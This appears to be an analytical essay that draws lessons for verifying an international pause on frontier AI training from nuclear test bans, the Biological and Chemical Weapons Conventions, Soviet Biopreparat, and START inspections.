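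It is debatable whether the Soviet Union broke a promise, because no text recorded exactly what the three governments had agreed to. President Eisenhower had also announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from January 1960 if it gave notice, and France began testing in February 1960.

Weapons research also continued during the pause. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments that produced almost no nuclear yield, mainly to check that weapons would not go off by accident. American officials decided that these were not tests. A laboratory under an AI pause could similarly argue that small training runs fall outside the pause, and it might also have good safety reasons for wanting them.

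Negotiators hoped to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviets would accept only two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, therefore covers only the atmosphere, space and the sea, where each side could detect explosions with its own equipment.

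The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow the development of weapons. The two superpowers had carried out 568 tests by the end of 1963, and they carried out 1,177 more, all underground, before they stopped in the early 1990s. Governments had left underground tests legal because they were difficult to verify, and testing moved there.

A later treaty resembles a threshold pause more closely. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990. Until then, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they disagreed with other experts about how to convert seismic readings into yields. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped settle the question. Governments that limited AI training to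 10²⁵ operations would need a similar exercise early, because they could easily disagree about how to count operations.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless refrained from open testing since the 1990s. Stopping was easier because they could use supercomputers to simulate how old weapons age. Armed forces might likewise accept a halt to frontier training more readily if they could keep improving how they use existing models.

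### A civilian cover for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members but no inspectors. It bans germs only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory's legality depends largely on its owner's intent. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

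The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. This cover gave it an innocent reason to hire biologists and buy fermentation equipment. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet programme employed about twice as many.

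In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Soviet biological weapons programme remained largely hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, though their hosts obstructed them. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Finke cites this as a rare confession by a party to such a treaty. Russia then agreed to reciprocal visits but never opened its military laboratories to the Americans or the British.

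Biopreparat gives little reason to expect whistleblowers to expose a secret AI programme. If only 3,000 of its staff knew its real purpose, it had one important defector, Pasechnik, in roughly 45,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret programme with 200 staff would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a given year. The chance should be higher for an American laboratory, because the Soviet Union made it very hard to leave and punished disloyalty severely. A Chinese military laboratory might be closer to the Soviet case.

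The convention's allowance for defensive work has also caused trouble. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. American officials considered the projects lawful because they were meant to help understand the threat. A foreign inspector would have struggled to tell them from the early stages of a weapons programme. Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft system of inspections, partly because it might expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

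If an AI pause bound only companies, a cheat would hide forbidden civilian research inside a permitted military programme. The Soviet Union did the opposite, hiding forbidden weapons research inside a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Hiding research in a military programme would probably be easier, because Biopreparat had to pose as a drug maker, whereas a military laboratory can turn visitors away without giving a reason. An exemption for "defensive" AI would be little better, because the same models can also be used to attack.

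### Inspections that worked, and one that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, unlike the biological convention. They watched members destroy all their declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a military exemption, but a small one. Each member may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medicine and research on protection against attack. It must declare the plants that make them and let inspectors in. A defence ministry can therefore test gas masks against real nerve agents without building a stockpile. For AI, the equivalent would be a fixed amount of training compute for the armed forces, in declared data centres that inspectors could visit.

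The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed by Soviet scientists nearly killed the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

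For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member has ever done so. The rules favour the accuser, since the convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site, which gives it time to remove evidence. An inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state. The accuser might also have to reveal its intelligence sources and could face an inspection demand in return.

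Governments have never used the stronger challenge inspections available against chemical weapons, so they seem unlikely to rely on the weaker version in the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own sites.

Inspections under the START treaties worked better, and they took place at military bases. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects without seeing their design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Inspections never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

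These inspections are the best evidence that armed forces will sometimes open secret sites to a rival. It helped that missiles are large, that satellites could find most of their bases, and that inspectors could get the information the treaty required by counting the warheads on a missile. Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they have been used for. The two arsenals were also about the same size, so each side learned about as much as it revealed. American AI laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so equal access may not seem an equal exchange to either government.

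### How far the nuclear comparison holds

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Critics such as Amir answer that inspectors would have too little to look at. Scher supports an agreement but says AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. He is probably right about research, but the objection is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, and weaker still if the limit covers every owner.

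AI's civilian value is a more serious problem for the comparison. A country that gave up nuclear weapons kept its power stations, and one that gave up nerve gas kept its chemical industry. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would expect unrestricted development to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. They would give up that growth as well as a military advantage, and none of these treaties required both. The problem is worst for a companies-only pause, which would sacrifice much of the economic benefit without stopping the military race.

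The politics differ too. The superpowers could enforce the NPT together because it kept other countries from getting the nuclear weapons that both already had. Washington and Beijing might want a similar deal on AI, in which they kept their own frontier programmes and jointly denied them to everyone else. This could help keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But it would exempt the two most advanced programmes in the world, so it would do little to address the fear that developers will lose control of their AI.

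Treaty exemptions that depended on the owner's purpose, such as the one for defensive biology, led to disputes that nobody could settle. Measurable limits, such as one tonne of chemicals or 150 kilotons for a nuclear test, gave inspectors something to check, although governments argued for years about how to measure compliance. This record favours a pause defined by a threshold, with a small, declared military allowance, over one with a general exemption for national security.

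Finke thinks governments accepted nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war could destroy them. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and he signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI treaty would be about as worried, and points out that leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk to nuclear war. But most signatories were researchers and executives, and the American president calls the danger a hoax.
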